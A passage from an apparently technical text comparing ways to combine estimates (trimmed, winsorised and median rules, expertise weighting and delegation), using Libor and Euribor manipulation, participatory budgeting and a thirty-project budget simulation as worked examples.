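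Trimming removes any extra benefit from an extreme false report, but a modest one can still move the mean. If the bank at 3.07 had reported 3.12, it would have raised the trimmed mean by exactly as much as a report of 4.07, without attracting attention. Eisl and colleagues cite Snider and Youle (2010), who reasoned that banks wanting to move Libor would report rates close to the cut-off, and found signs that they did.

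### When several banks lie together

With p = 4, the trimmed and winsorised means can tolerate four bad reports. If the four lowest banks in the example all report 4.07, both rules discard those reports as the four highest and give 3.115, which is 0.04 too high but still within the range of the honest reports.

Both rules fail if a fifth bank lies, because one false report is then neither trimmed nor replaced. If the five lowest banks all report 4.07, the trimmed mean is 3.24, the winsorised mean is 3.41, the median is 3.125 and the plain mean is 3.40. Winsorising is no better here than taking the plain mean, because the fifth-highest report, now false, fills five of the sixteen places in the winsorised mean. If the five banks raised their reports by another point, the trimmed mean would rise by 1/8 of a point and the winsorised mean by 5/16.

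The breakdown point of both rules is therefore (p+1)/N, here 5/16, compared with 8/16 for the median. For the panels of June 2012, it was two banks of seven for the Australian dollar, five of eighteen for the US dollar and seven of 43 for Euribor. As a share of the panel, Euribor's is the lowest, at 16 per cent. But large panels are safer even with light trimming, because it is harder to find seven banks willing to lie than two.

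According to the University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017), researchers there and at DIW Berlin showed that whole subsets of the major banks could have taken part in a cartel, which many people had thought impossible. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks were still vulnerable after the reforms of the time.

### How far banks could have moved the real rates

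Eisl and colleagues used the panels' actual reports to measure how far one, two or three lying banks could have moved the benchmark. They used the three-month rates on 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day they replaced the lowest report with a copy of the highest and recalculated the benchmark, then did the same with the two lowest and the three lowest reports.

On 29 June 2012, for example, the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel reported 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 per cent. Changing the 3.90 to 4.03 raises the trimmed mean from 4.004 to 4.012, or 0.8 basis points, but raises the median by 1 basis point. The median's weakness in the sixteen-bank example therefore also appears in real data.

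Over the whole period, though, the median was least affected by a single lying bank on all three panels. The table gives the average effects in basis points.

| Rule | Australian dollar, 1 bank | Australian dollar, 3 banks | US dollar, 1 bank | US dollar, 3 banks | Euribor, 1 bank | Euribor, 3 banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.46 | 3.28 | 0.74 | 1.88 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
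| Median | 0.98 | 3.82 | 0.27 | 1.14 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

These effects are small, but a trader needed only a small distortion to profit. Deutsche Bank's exposure was 68 million euros per basis point, so a shift of 0.45 basis points would have been worth about 30 million euros.

The size of the panel affected how far one bank could move the rate at least as much as the averaging rule did. One bank could move the plain mean of the larger Euribor panel's reports by less than it could move the trimmed mean of either Libor panel. Switching Euribor from the trimmed mean to the median would have halved the effect of one bank's false report.

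With three liars on the Australian panel, the ranking of the rules reverses and the median does worst. The panel had eight banks for most of the period. If the three lowest of the eight copy the highest report, the four highest reports are identical, and the median lands halfway between the two highest honest reports. The mean still includes the remaining lower reports. Eisl and colleagues conclude that no choice of rule can fix collusion on such a small panel, and that the organisers would need to add banks. That was easier for Euribor than for Libor, because each new Libor bank would have brought its own credit risk into the average.

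They also tested a lottery that trims the reports as usual, then picks one of the remaining ones at random as the day's rate. A liar's effect was about the same on average as under the trimmed mean, but less predictable. They did not test winsorising.

Their method makes the plain mean look harder to manipulate than it is, because it caps false reports at the highest honest one. A single bank on any of these panels would have gained nothing by exceeding that cap under the actual trimmed mean, but it could have kept raising a plain mean by reporting as high a rate as it dared. The method also treats the recorded reports as honest, although some were probably already false.

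Robust rules gave the least protection when banks disagreed most. Three lying banks could have moved US dollar Libor by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007, and by 2.15 from then until June 2012. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the highest and lowest dollar reports were more than a percentage point apart. Trimming stops a liar from pulling the result beyond the honest reports, but this limit is weak when the honest reports are far apart. Honest estimates from groups valuing an unfamiliar project may well be far apart too.

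Eisl and colleagues think it was close to impossible to tell from the reports who was lying. On the Australian panel, a bank's rank changed from one day to the next by an average of 13.5 per cent of the panel's size, and banks regularly switched between being excluded as too high and excluded as too low. Prosecutors relied on emails and telephone calls instead. The journal version of the study, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), again finds that other rules could have significantly reduced the effect of manipulation.

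### Better data, similar rules

The reforms mainly changed the data. Martin Wheatley, who reviewed Libor for the British government, proposed ten of them in *Independent review into LIBOR published* (2012). Among other things, he wanted banks to support their reports with evidence of relevant transactions, and he wanted the British Bankers' Association to give up control of the rate.

Libor's last bank panel, for US dollars, closed in June 2023. The main replacements use the rates on actual overnight loans, but calculating them still requires combining many numbers into one. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes SOFR, the dollar rate, as a median weighted by loan size. The Bank of England's sterling rate, SONIA, is a trimmed mean of the middle half of lending by volume.

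Euribor still has a panel, but its administrator, the European Money Markets Institute (EMMI), has moved it from quotes to a method based on transactions. The changes EMMI lists alongside its current rules include the end of "Level 3", which had let banks fall back on their own models and judgement. The trimming has stayed the same. According to the Corporate Finance Institute's *Euro Interbank Offered Rate (Euribor)*, the calculation still drops the highest and lowest 15 per cent of contributions.

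Participatory budgets usually can't follow this example, because projects such as playgrounds aren't traded on a market. An agency can still ask groups to show the evidence behind their estimates, since that part of the reform doesn't need a market.

### Where the two rules came from

Trimming is much older than Libor. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, traces it to an anonymous article of 1821 and notes that people with no training in statistics use it too. The statistician John Tukey later proposed winsorising because he thought it would be better to reduce the influence of extreme values than to drop them.

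Huber (2002) recalls in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that, a few years later, trimming turned out to do exactly what winsorising was supposed to do. When the bank at 3.07, one of the sixteen, reported 4.07 instead, the trimmed mean changed as if the bank had reported 3.12, the nearest rate outside the old cut-off. Dropping a report from the top of the list has the effect of pulling it in to the edge. The winsorised mean also pulls it in, but then relies heavily on the two reports at the edges, each of which fills five of the sixteen places.

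In Huber's view, Tukey's main contribution was to show in 1960 how badly the mean can do when errors are almost normal. Tukey modelled the errors with the mixture of careful and careless judges already described, with careless errors three times as large. If one judge in ten is careless, and σ is the standard deviation of a careful judge's errors, the variance of a single estimate is 0.9σ² + 0.1 × 9σ² = 1.8σ², nearly double the σ² it would be if every judge were careful.

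Such contamination seems to be common. Hampel collected reports of 8 to 12 per cent gross errors in a clinic's medical data and 5 to 7 per cent in seismogram readings, and concluded that 5 to 10 per cent was "the rule rather than the exception".

In the 1960s Huber developed estimators that limit the influence of any one observation. An error up to a chosen size k counts in full, and a larger one counts only as k. This has much the same purpose as winsorising, but the cut-off depends on an estimate's distance from the centre, not its rank. If all the estimates lie close together, none of them loses any influence, whereas trimming always drops 2p of them.

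### What the protection costs

Like the median, a trimmed mean loses some precision when the errors are clean. To see how much, suppose the organisers trim a share α of the estimates from each end, and in a large group this cuts off every error larger than q. Pull each of those errors back to q, and let V be the variance of the altered errors. Then

variance of the trimmed mean ≈ V / (N(1 − 2α)²).

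With normal errors and a quarter trimmed at each end, q is 0.674σ and V is 0.299σ². Dividing V by (1/2)²N gives the trimmed mean a variance of 1.195σ²/N, compared with σ²/N for the mean. The trimmed mean's efficiency relative to the mean is 1/1.195, or 84 per cent.

The next table gives large-sample efficiencies calculated this way, with a similar formula for the winsorised mean. A figure above 100 means the rule is more precise than the plain mean.

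| Rule | Clean normal errors | One judge in ten with errors three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean, 15% at each end | 91 | 137 |
| Winsorised mean, 15% at each end | 94 | 136 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% at each end | 84 | 129 |
| Winsorised mean, 25% at each end | 88 | 133 |
| Median | 64 | 100 |

Trimming at Euribor's level loses 9 per cent of efficiency if all the judges are careful, and gains 37 per cent if one in ten is careless. Few agencies could be sure enough of their judges to reject trimming. The median loses far more efficiency when all the judges are careful, and gains none when contamination is this mild. It has an advantage when errors are more extreme, or when there are more liars than p allows for.

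Even lighter trimming is enough for Tukey's model. Hampel reports that a mean with 6 per cent trimmed at each end is more than about 95 per cent as precise as the best possible rule for any careless share from zero to a tenth. The plain mean falls to about 70 per cent. A panel of five can't trim as little as 6 per cent, because removing one estimate from each end (p = 1) already drops 40 per cent of the estimates.

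Small panels lose less efficiency from trimming than large ones. Sarkar (2024), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Estimators*, simulated samples of ten with purely normal errors and trimmed or winsorised about a quarter of the values at each end. Both the trimmed and the winsorised mean were about 91 per cent efficient, compared with 73 per cent for the median.

Tukey's careless judges err in both directions, so their errors make the mean less precise but not wrong on average. Errors in one direction are worse because they bias the mean. In another of Sarkar's simulations, 99 per cent of the values came from a normal distribution centred on 170 and 1 per cent from one centred on 80, so the mean was about 0.9 too low on average, however large the sample. With 5,000 values, its average squared error was nearly 20 times that of the trimmed mean and about 18 times that of the winsorised mean.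 Banks that want a higher rate, or groups that want their project built, also err in one direction.

How heavily an agency should trim depends on how many bad estimates it expects. Huber thinks that insisting on a breakdown point close to 50 per cent without a good reason is as foolish as accepting one below 5 per cent. Hampel adds that robust rules are unsuitable when people really differ and the aim is to find their true average, as with incomes. A project that would leave one group 50 units worse off and benefit four others is such a case.

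Huber reports that Tukey advised using both ordinary and robust methods routinely, and thinking hard when they differ enough to matter. The agency would fund project C under the mean but not under the trimmed mean, so it should ask the fifth group how it arrived at 41.

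## Two projects judged by groups of unequal expertise: when weighting by expertise wins

Under trimming and winsorising, an estimate's weight depends only on where it falls among the others. An agency often also knows something about the groups' expertise. If residents propose a wind farm, for example, it may know that the energy co-operative has built turbines before and that the sports club has not. Minimum-variance weighting and delegation use this knowledge. How much this improves the estimate depends on how unequal the groups' expertise is and how well the agency knows which groups to trust.

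To study this, Ge and colleagues adapted a model from management research. Csaszar and Eggers (2013), in *Organizational Decision Making*, compared four ways for a firm to judge an opportunity: one manager decides, the firm delegates to an expert, the managers vote, or the firm averages their opinions. Every project in the model has a type t, a number between 0 and 10 that stands for its subject, and every judge has an expertise e on the same line. The numbers are only labels, so 2 might stand for forestry and 8 for energy. A judge's perception error is the distance between the two positions:

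σ_ij = |t_i − e_j|.

A group's perception error is the distance between its expertise and the project's type, so a group with expertise 3 has an error of 1 for a project of type 4 and an error of 5 for a project of type 8. Economists call this a Hotelling-type model, after Harold Hotelling's 1929 study of competition between shops along a street.

Ge and colleagues space the groups' expertise evenly from 5 − β to 5 + β, where β is the knowledge breadth. If β is 0, all the groups have the same expertise, 5. If β is 4, the expertise values of five groups are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

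The model is crude because a group whose expertise exactly matches a project makes no error at all, and because it places expertise on a single line when real expertise has more than one dimension. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, use the same line and don't expect extra dimensions to change much in how the rules compare. The model also assumes, less obviously, that each step along the line adds exactly one unit of value to the perception error. The rules therefore differ most when the projects' values are at most a few units apart, since almost any rule would find the better project if the gap were much larger.

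### Deriving the weights

Suppose N groups with independent, unbiased errors judge one project, and the agency gives group j the weight z_j. As long as the weights sum to 1, the combined value is unbiased, and its variance is

z₁²σ₁² + z₂²σ₂² + … + z_N²σ_N².

The agency wants this to be as small as possible. It can't simply set every weight to zero, because the weights have to sum to 1. The standard way to minimise something under such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier. Subtract λ(z₁ + … + z_N − 1) from the variance, where λ is an unknown constant, and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

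2z_jσ_j² − λ = 0, so z_j = λ / (2σ_j²).

The variance grows at the rate 2z_jσ_j² as group j gets more weight. If two groups had different rates, the agency could reduce the variance by moving a little weight from the group with the higher rate to the other, so all the rates are equal at the best weights.

Each weight is therefore the same constant divided by σ_j². For the weights to sum to 1, the constant λ/2 must be 1/(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_N²). This is the formula for minimum-variance weighting given earlier. Putting the weights back into the variance gives

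minimum variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_N²).

Equal weighting has a variance of (σ₁² + … + σ_N²)/N². Dividing this by the minimum variance gives

[(σ₁² + … + σ_N²) / N] ÷ [N / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_N²)].

The first bracket is the arithmetic mean of the σ² and the second is their harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is larger than their harmonic mean unless all the numbers are equal, in which case the two means are the same. So if the agency knows the perception errors, minimum-variance weighting has a smaller variance than equal weighting unless every group is equally precise.

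Minimum-variance weighting also beats delegating to the best group whenever that group makes some error. Each additional group increases the sum of the 1/σ², so the minimum variance is always below the best group's variance.

### Five groups and two projects

Suppose groups at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 judge two projects of type 6, one worth 1 and the other worth 2. Each project costs 1 and the budget is 1, so the agency can fund only one. The groups' perception errors are 5, 3, 1, 1 and 3.

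The groups at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have variances of 25, 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the mean has a variance of 45/25 = 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1.34. Minimum-variance weighting gives each group a weight proportional to 1/σ², which is 0.04, 0.111, 1, 1 and 0.111. These sum to 2.262, so the variance is 1/2.262 = 0.442 and the standard deviation is 0.66. The groups at 5 and 7 each get 44 per cent of the weight, those at 3 and 9 each get 5 per cent, and the group at 1 gets less than 2 per cent. Under delegation, the agency uses either the group at 5 or the group at 7, since both are one step from the projects, and the standard deviation is 1.

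The agency picks the better project if its combined value comes out higher. Let g be the standard deviation of each combined value. The difference between the two values is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation g√2, so the probability of the right choice is

Φ(1 / (g√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The expected value of the funded project is 1 plus this probability.

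| Rule | Standard deviation of the combined value | Probability of choosing the better project |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| Median | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Delegation | 1 | 0.76 |
| Minimum variance | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A coin toss would be right half the time. The mean adds 20 percentage points to that, and minimum-variance weighting adds 36. (With thirty projects, Ge and colleagues also found minimum-variance weighting best and delegation close behind.)

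The mean has a standard deviation of 1.34 here, compared with 1 for the central group alone. Much of this imprecision comes from the group at 1, without which the mean's standard deviation would fall to 1.12. In general, adding a group to a mean of N groups makes it more precise only if the new group's variance is less than 2 + 1/N times the average variance of the others. The four other groups have an average variance of 5, so the limit is 11.25, and the fifth group's variance is 25. Under minimum-variance weighting, the same group helps slightly because its weight is so small. Leaving it out would raise the standard deviation from 0.665 to 0.671.

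The advantage of weighting shrinks if all the groups are far from the project. Suppose the two projects were of type 16 instead of 6, outside every group's range of knowledge. The perception errors would be 15, 13, 11, 9 and 7, which are large but not very unequal. The ratio of the arithmetic to the harmonic mean of the variances would fall from 4.1 to 1.3. The standard deviation would be 5.1 for the mean, 4.4 for minimum-variance weighting and 7 for delegation. Their probabilities of choosing correctly would be 0.56, 0.56 and 0.54, so the choice of rule would hardly matter. Delegation does worst because it discards four estimates that are nearly as good as the one it keeps.

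This agrees with Csaszar and Eggers's conclusion that delegation works best when expertise is diverse, when the firm can identify the right expert, and when the firm's knowledge suits its environment. They cite Polaroid as an example of a poor fit, because some of its expertise became less useful when photography went digital.

### What the median can do without knowing the experts

The median treats all groups alike, yet in this example ranking the projects by it identifies the better one about as often as delegation does. Precise groups tend to give estimates close to the true value, so their estimates cluster near the middle and keep the median near that value.

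The large-sample formula used earlier for the median's variance, 1/(4Nf²), shows how strong this effect is. When perception errors differ, f is the average density of the groups' estimates at the true value. For normal errors, a single group's density there is 1/(σ√(2π)), so precise groups contribute the most. The standard deviation of the median is then

√(π/2) × √N / (1/σ₁ + … + 1/σ_N).

For the five groups, the formula gives about 0.98. It is only approximate for so few groups, and integrating over the five distributions gives the 1.06 in the table. The median's errors are also less close to a normal distribution than delegation's. Most are smaller, but a few are large, so the median can have a larger standard deviation and still choose between the projects as well as delegation does.

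Xia (2018) simulated a more extreme case in *Non-asymptotic bounds for percentiles of independent non-identical random variables*, mixing 80 estimates that had a standard deviation of 1,000 with a varying number that had a standard deviation of 1. About 18 precise estimates were enough to bring the median's typical error down to about 1. The mean of the same 98 estimates would have a standard deviation of about 91. If the agency knew which estimates were precise, minimum-variance weighting would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.24.

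However, the median can't make much use of a very small number of experts. Louati (2025) proves in *Performance of the empirical median for location estimation in heteroscedastic settings* that roughly the √N most precise estimates do not affect how the median's error scales. In a crowd of 100, ten perfect judges would improve the median very little. Minimum-variance weighting or delegation would give the exact value with just one of them, if the agency could identify that judge.

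### How widely should expertise be spread?

The example above fixed the projects' types. To see how knowledge breadth affects each rule, Ge and colleagues averaged over all combinations of types between 0 and 10 for two projects worth 1 and 2. The expected value of the funded project could range from 1.5, for a coin toss, to 2, for a perfect choice.

If one group at the centre of the line judges everything, the expected value is 1.626, so that group picks the better project about 63 per cent of the time. Neither figure depends on β or the number of groups, because the central group is always at 5.

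The mean is at its best when β is 0 and all groups share the same central expertise.

| Number of groups, all at the centre | Expected value under the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 1.700 |
| 5 | 1.744 |
| 7 | 1.776 |

These gains come entirely from averaging independent errors, since the additional groups know nothing that the first doesn't. Each further pair of groups adds a smaller gain than the pair before.

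Spreading the groups out makes the mean worse. For a project at distance d from the centre, the variance of the mean works out as

[d² + β²(N + 1) / (3(N − 1))] / N.

The second term in the brackets is the variance of the groups' positions, and it grows with β whatever the project. A group that moves away from the centre gets better at judging projects on its own side and worse at judging those on the other. Because errors are squared, the losses outweigh the gains. With three groups, the mean is less precise than the central group alone once β exceeds about 1.7 times d, or with any spread if the project lies at the centre.

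Delegation needs some spread. When β is 0, delegation gives the same 1.626 as the central group, since all groups have the same expertise. As β grows, more projects have a specialist nearby. The best arrangement divides the line into N equal slices and puts one group in the middle of each, so that no project is more than 5/N from its nearest group. This requires

β = 5 − 5/N,

which is 10/3 for three groups, 4 for five and 30/7 for seven. Ge and colleagues' numerical results agree well with these figures. The five groups at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 therefore have the ideal spread for delegation.

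With the ideal spreads, delegation in the model has an expected value of about 1.80 for three groups, 1.90 for five and 1.95 for seven. Delegating to the right one of three well-placed specialists is therefore slightly better than averaging the estimates of seven generalists, which gives 1.776.

Beyond the ideal spread, delegation gets worse again because the outer groups become experts on projects that nobody proposes. A group drops out once every project is closer to a neighbouring group. With five groups, this happens to the outer pair when β reaches 20/3. The remaining three are then at 5/3, 5 and 25/3, the ideal positions for three groups, so the decline levels off before it resumes. With three groups, the outer two drop out when β reaches 10, leaving only the central group, and the expected value returns to 1.626.

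The median of three groups also does best at a moderate spread, but its peak is lower than delegation's. Suppose one group knows a project's value exactly and the other two don't. Delegation would always use the exact estimate. The median equals the exact estimate only if one of the other estimates is too high and the other too low, which happens half the time. Otherwise, both err in the same direction, and the median is whichever of the two is closer to the true value.

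Ge and colleagues also give an incorrect formula for the standard deviation of this median, setting it equal to the perception error of whichever group gave the middle estimate. But that group changes from one set of estimates to the next, and an estimate that ends up in the middle is usually closer to the truth than a typical estimate from the same group. For three groups that each have a perception error of 1, the formula gives 1, while the true standard deviation of the median is about 0.67. Their integral for the median adds up all possible orders of the groups and doesn't rely on this formula.

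### How accurate the weights have to be

So far we have assumed that the agency knows every perception error. In practice it has to guess them. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) cites research showing that groups find it hard to recognise their experts. Reputation, age and gender can distort judgements of who is an expert, and the plain average often does surprisingly well. The paper then examines how wrong the weights can be before equal weighting beats them.

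Two groups are enough to see the answer. Let their perception errors be 1 and 2, with independent, unbiased errors. If the better group gets the weight w, the variance of the combined value is

w² + 4(1 − w)² = 0.8 + 5(w − 0.8)².

The better group's best weight, w*, is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weighting. The variance rises symmetrically on either side of w*, so any weight between 1/2 and 2w* − 1/2 gives a lower variance than equal weighting. Here the upper limit is 1.1, so even giving the better group all the weight is an improvement.

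The limit on the more expert group's weight is tighter when the groups are closer in expertise. If the perception errors are 1 and 1.2, the best weight for the more expert group is 0.59, and anything above 0.68 is worse than equal weighting. Delegating to that group would give a variance of 1, compared with 0.61 for the mean, so an agency that can barely tell the groups' expertise apart does better to average their estimates than to choose one.

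For larger numbers of groups, *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves two separate conditions, either of which is enough for unequal weights to beat equal ones:

- More precise groups get at least as much weight as less precise ones, and no ratio between two groups' weights is more extreme than the ideal ratio.
- Every group's weight lies somewhere between 1/N and its ideal weight.

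The weights can be very rough and still meet the first condition. Suppose the agency knows only that the groups at 5 and 7 are better than the other three at judging projects of type 6, and gives each of them double weight. The ideal weights would give each of them at least nine times the weight of any other group, but doubling still lowers the standard deviation of the combined estimate from 1.34 to 1.02 and raises the probability of choosing the better project from 0.70 to 0.76.

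The second condition can hold even when some groups are weighted in the wrong order. If the five groups have weights of 0.19, 0.12, 0.25, 0.32 and 0.12, the group at 1 counts for more than the groups at 3 and 9, even though it is the least precise of all. The weighted estimate's standard deviation is 1.15, still well below the mean's.

Neither condition covers an agency that mistakes the worse group for the better one. If the two groups have perception errors of 1 and 2 and the agency gives the worse group a weight of 0.8, the variance is 2.6, more than twice that of equal weighting. If the agency identifies the better group with probability q, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 beat equal weighting on average only when q is above 0.75. Delegation beats equal weighting on average only when q is above about 0.92, because a mistake leaves the agency with only the worse estimate.

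The agency can allow for its own doubt by moving the weights towards equality. If q is the probability that it has correctly identified the better group, the best weight for that group is (1 + 3q)/5. At q = 0.75 this weight is 0.65, which gives an average variance of 1.14, while a weight of 0.8 gives 1.25, the same as equal weighting. The adjusted weights have a lower average variance than equal weights whenever q is above one half.

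Böttcher and Klingebiel found that delegation is similarly sensitive to mistakes when there are many projects. In their simulations, three judges chose ten projects out of 100. Once about 13 per cent of the projects went to the wrong judge, delegation was no longer much better than having every judge rank all the projects and adding up the ranks.

Another possibility is to let the groups rate themselves. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* studies a scheme in which each group says how much weight it would deserve among N − 1 typical colleagues, all of them with the same variance s². A group with variance σ² asks for

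s² / (s² + (N − 1)σ²),

and the agency scales the requests so that they sum to 1. Suppose again that there are two groups with perception errors of 1 and 2, and that each knows its own precision. If both assume that s² is 1, the better group ends up with a weight of 0.71 and the variance is 0.84. If both assume that s² is 4, the variance is 0.97. If they think colleagues are hopeless and put s² at 100, both ask for almost everything, the weights come out nearly equal, and the variance is 1.23.

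So groups produce better weights when they think highly of their colleagues, even too highly. All of these variances are below the 1.25 of equal weighting, but the scheme depends on the groups being honest. A group that wants a project funded can overstate its own expertise as easily as the project's value.

### When errors are correlated

The weights derived above also assume that the groups err independently. Suppose instead that two groups' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall in exact proportion. The best weight for the first group is then

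w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), in 1969 Bates and Granger proposed weighting pairs of forecasts to minimise the variance in this way, and in 1974 Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets.

With perception errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives w* = (4 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 1. The better group should get all the weight, so delegation is the best rule. The second group's estimate has some value on its own, but it adds only noise to the first group's estimate.

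At higher correlations, the worse group's weight becomes negative. If ρ is 0.8, the better group gets a weight of 1.33 and the other gets −0.33. The negative weight makes sense because the groups share most of their errors, and those errors affect the worse group's estimates more. If the worse group's estimate is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, so the best guess is below both. However, an agency would find it hard to explain to residents that a project lost its funding because a group gave it a high estimate.

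*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that highly correlated forecasts tend to get negative weights unless the forecaster rules out such weights. Ruling them out has the same effect as treating the errors as less correlated than they are. If the agency in the example did this, it would give the better group all the weight and get a variance of 1 instead of 0.8.

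An agency that overlooks a correlation doesn't necessarily lose by weighting. If ρ is 0.5 and the agency still uses 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 1.12. This is a little worse than delegation's 1 but much better than equal weighting's 1.75. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves a general version of this result. If the weights meet either of the two conditions above, they still beat equal weighting as long as the more heavily weighted groups share no more error with the others than the less heavily weighted groups do. (The paper measures shared error by covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.)

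Weighting by expertise can do worse than equal weighting when the experts share errors. Suppose two expert groups with a perception error of 1 rely on the same report, so that their errors are identical, while a third group with a perception error of 1.2 works independently. Weighting by 1/σ² gives the two expert groups 74 per cent of the weight and a variance of 0.65. Equal weighting gives them 67 per cent and a variance of 0.60. Counting them as one group gives them 59 per cent and the lowest possible variance, 0.59. Experts may well have trained at the same schools and use the same models, so an agency that weights by expertise should check whether its experts have separate sources.

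### When the expert is biased

Perception errors measure only scatter. When some groups are also biased, the relevant measure is the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

Take the groups with perception errors of 1 and 2 again, with independent errors, and suppose the better one overestimates the project by b on average. The mean squared errors are

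- 0.8 + 0.64b² for weights of 0.8 and 0.2,
- 1.25 + 0.25b² for equal weights.

These are equal when b² = 0.45/0.39, or b ≈ 1.07. If the better group's bias is larger than this, equal weighting is more accurate, because it gives the biased estimate less weight. A bias of 1.07 is only slightly larger than that group's perception error.

If both groups have the same bias, it affects every set of weights equally, and weighting by expertise keeps its advantage in variance. If only the worse group is biased, the advantage grows. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* gives a general theorem under which weights meeting either of the earlier conditions still beat equal ones if the weighted average of the biases is closer to zero than their plain average. Under the same theorem, equal weighting wins if the square of the weighted average exceeds the square of the plain average by more than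 the variance of the mean. For the two groups, this guarantees a win for equal weighting only when b is above 1.79. The theorem doesn't settle the cases between 0 and 1.79, but direct calculation shows that equal weighting wins once b exceeds 1.07.

With enough groups, the rule with the smaller combined bias is better, provided that no group keeps a large share of the weight.

These results are about estimating the value of a single project. In a choice between two projects of equal cost, a group's bias matters only if it favours one of them. If the better group overrates both by the same amount, the errors cancel and the agency's choice doesn't change. The errors wouldn't cancel in the setting that Csaszar and Eggers studied, where the firm judges each project alone and an optimistic expert could get bad ones approved.

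But if the better group favours the worse project, even a small bias can remove the advantage of weighting by expertise. Suppose two groups judge projects worth 1 and 2. The better group has a perception error of 1 on each project and the other group has an error of 2, and the better group overrates only the project worth 1. Without any bias, expertise weights choose correctly 79 per cent of the time and equal weights 74 per cent. With a bias of 0.5, both choose correctly 68 per cent of the time. With a bias of 1, expertise weights are right 56 per cent of the time and equal weights 62 per cent. Equal weights therefore become better once the bias exceeds 0.5, less than half the 1.07 needed when estimating a value. If the energy co-operative would build the wind farm itself, the agency could still rely on the co-operative's expertise when comparing other groups' energy projects, but should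 give it less weight, or none, when judging the co-operative's own.

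## Thirty projects under one budget: the rules compared by simulation

Most agencies can afford only some of the projects on their long lists, so what counts is the total value of everything they fund. Ge and colleagues simulated this with thirty projects, worth 1, 2, 3, ..., 30, and a budget of 15.

In one version, every project costs 1, so the agency can fund half of them. The best choice is the fifteen projects worth 16 to 30, which total 345. Picking fifteen at random would give 232.5 on average. In the other version, a project worth i costs 2(31 − i)/31, so better projects are cheaper. The project worth 30 costs about 0.06, and the project worth 1 costs 1.94. The budget covers the 21 best projects, which total 420.

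The groups' perception errors follow the same expertise line as before. In each run, the computer draws a type between 0 and 10 for every project and an estimate from every group, combines the estimates by one of the rules, and solves the knapsack problem with the combined values. The score is the true value of the selected projects. Ge and colleagues averaged the score over 500,000 random sets of project types, and repeated the simulation for 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 groups and for many values of the knowledge breadth β.

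The simulation sets p, the number of estimates trimmed or winsorised at each end, to 0.2 times the number of groups, rounded to the nearest whole number. With three groups, 0.6 rounds to 1, which leaves only the middle estimate, so both rules give the median. With five or seven groups p is still 1, and with nine or eleven it is 2. Because of the rounding, the trimmed mean drops 67 per cent of the estimates with three groups, 40 per cent with five, 29 per cent with seven, 44 per cent with nine and 36 per cent with eleven. Differences in results between panel sizes may therefore partly reflect how heavily the estimates were trimmed.

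### Which rule chose best

Minimum-variance weighting gave the highest total in both versions, and Ge and colleagues describe delegation as close behind. As with two projects, delegation does well only when expertise varies somewhat, and the plain mean beats it when β is 0.

The differences between the rules are small when costs are equal, and a rough calculation shows why. An error ε in a project's combined value matters only if it moves the project across the line between funded and unfunded projects, which lies at about 15.5. A project x units from the line costs the agency x if it ends up on the wrong side. Since the projects are one unit apart, adding up these losses on both sides of the line gives approximately

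∫₀^∞ x·P(ε > x) dx + ∫₀^∞ x·P(ε < −x) dx = E(ε²)/2.

The agency's loss is therefore about half the mean squared error of the combined values. If the central group judges everything alone, its mean squared error is the average of (t − 5)² over all types t, which is 25/3, so the loss is about 4.2. The next table applies the formula to three groups. Its values are approximations rather than simulation output, and most are slightly too high.

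| Rule, three groups | Loss at β = 0 | Loss at β = 3.33 | Loss at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central group alone | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Mean | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Median, trimmed and winsorised means | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Delegation | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum variance | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Even the largest loss in the table is only about 1 per cent of 345, because the perception errors are small compared with the range of project values and the agency mostly confuses projects of nearly equal value. So the simulation is better evidence for the ranking of the rules than for the importance of choosing the right one. The choice matters much more when groups judge badly. If all perception errors were four times as large, the mean squared errors would be sixteen times as large, and the gap between the mean and minimum-variance weighting at β = 3.33 would grow from about 2 units to roughly 30.

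### Spread of expertise and number of groups

The mean does worse as the groups' expertise becomes more spread out, as it did with two projects. With three groups and β = 5, it is no better than the central group alone. Adding groups reduces this effect. With nine groups and the same spread, the mean's loss calculated from the formula is about 1.0. Ge and colleagues found that nearly every rule improves as groups are added.

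The median of three groups again performs slightly better when the groups' expertise varies moderately. With more groups, the median, trimmed mean and winsorised mean are no longer the same. Trimming and winsorising limit the effect of the most extreme estimates, which become more common as expertise varies more, so this variation should worsen their results less than it worsens the mean's.

When β is 0, all groups have equal weight, so minimum-variance weighting has the same loss as the mean. It does best at a moderate spread, for the same reason that delegation did with two projects. When the spread is very wide, only the central group counts, and the loss rises back towards 4.2.

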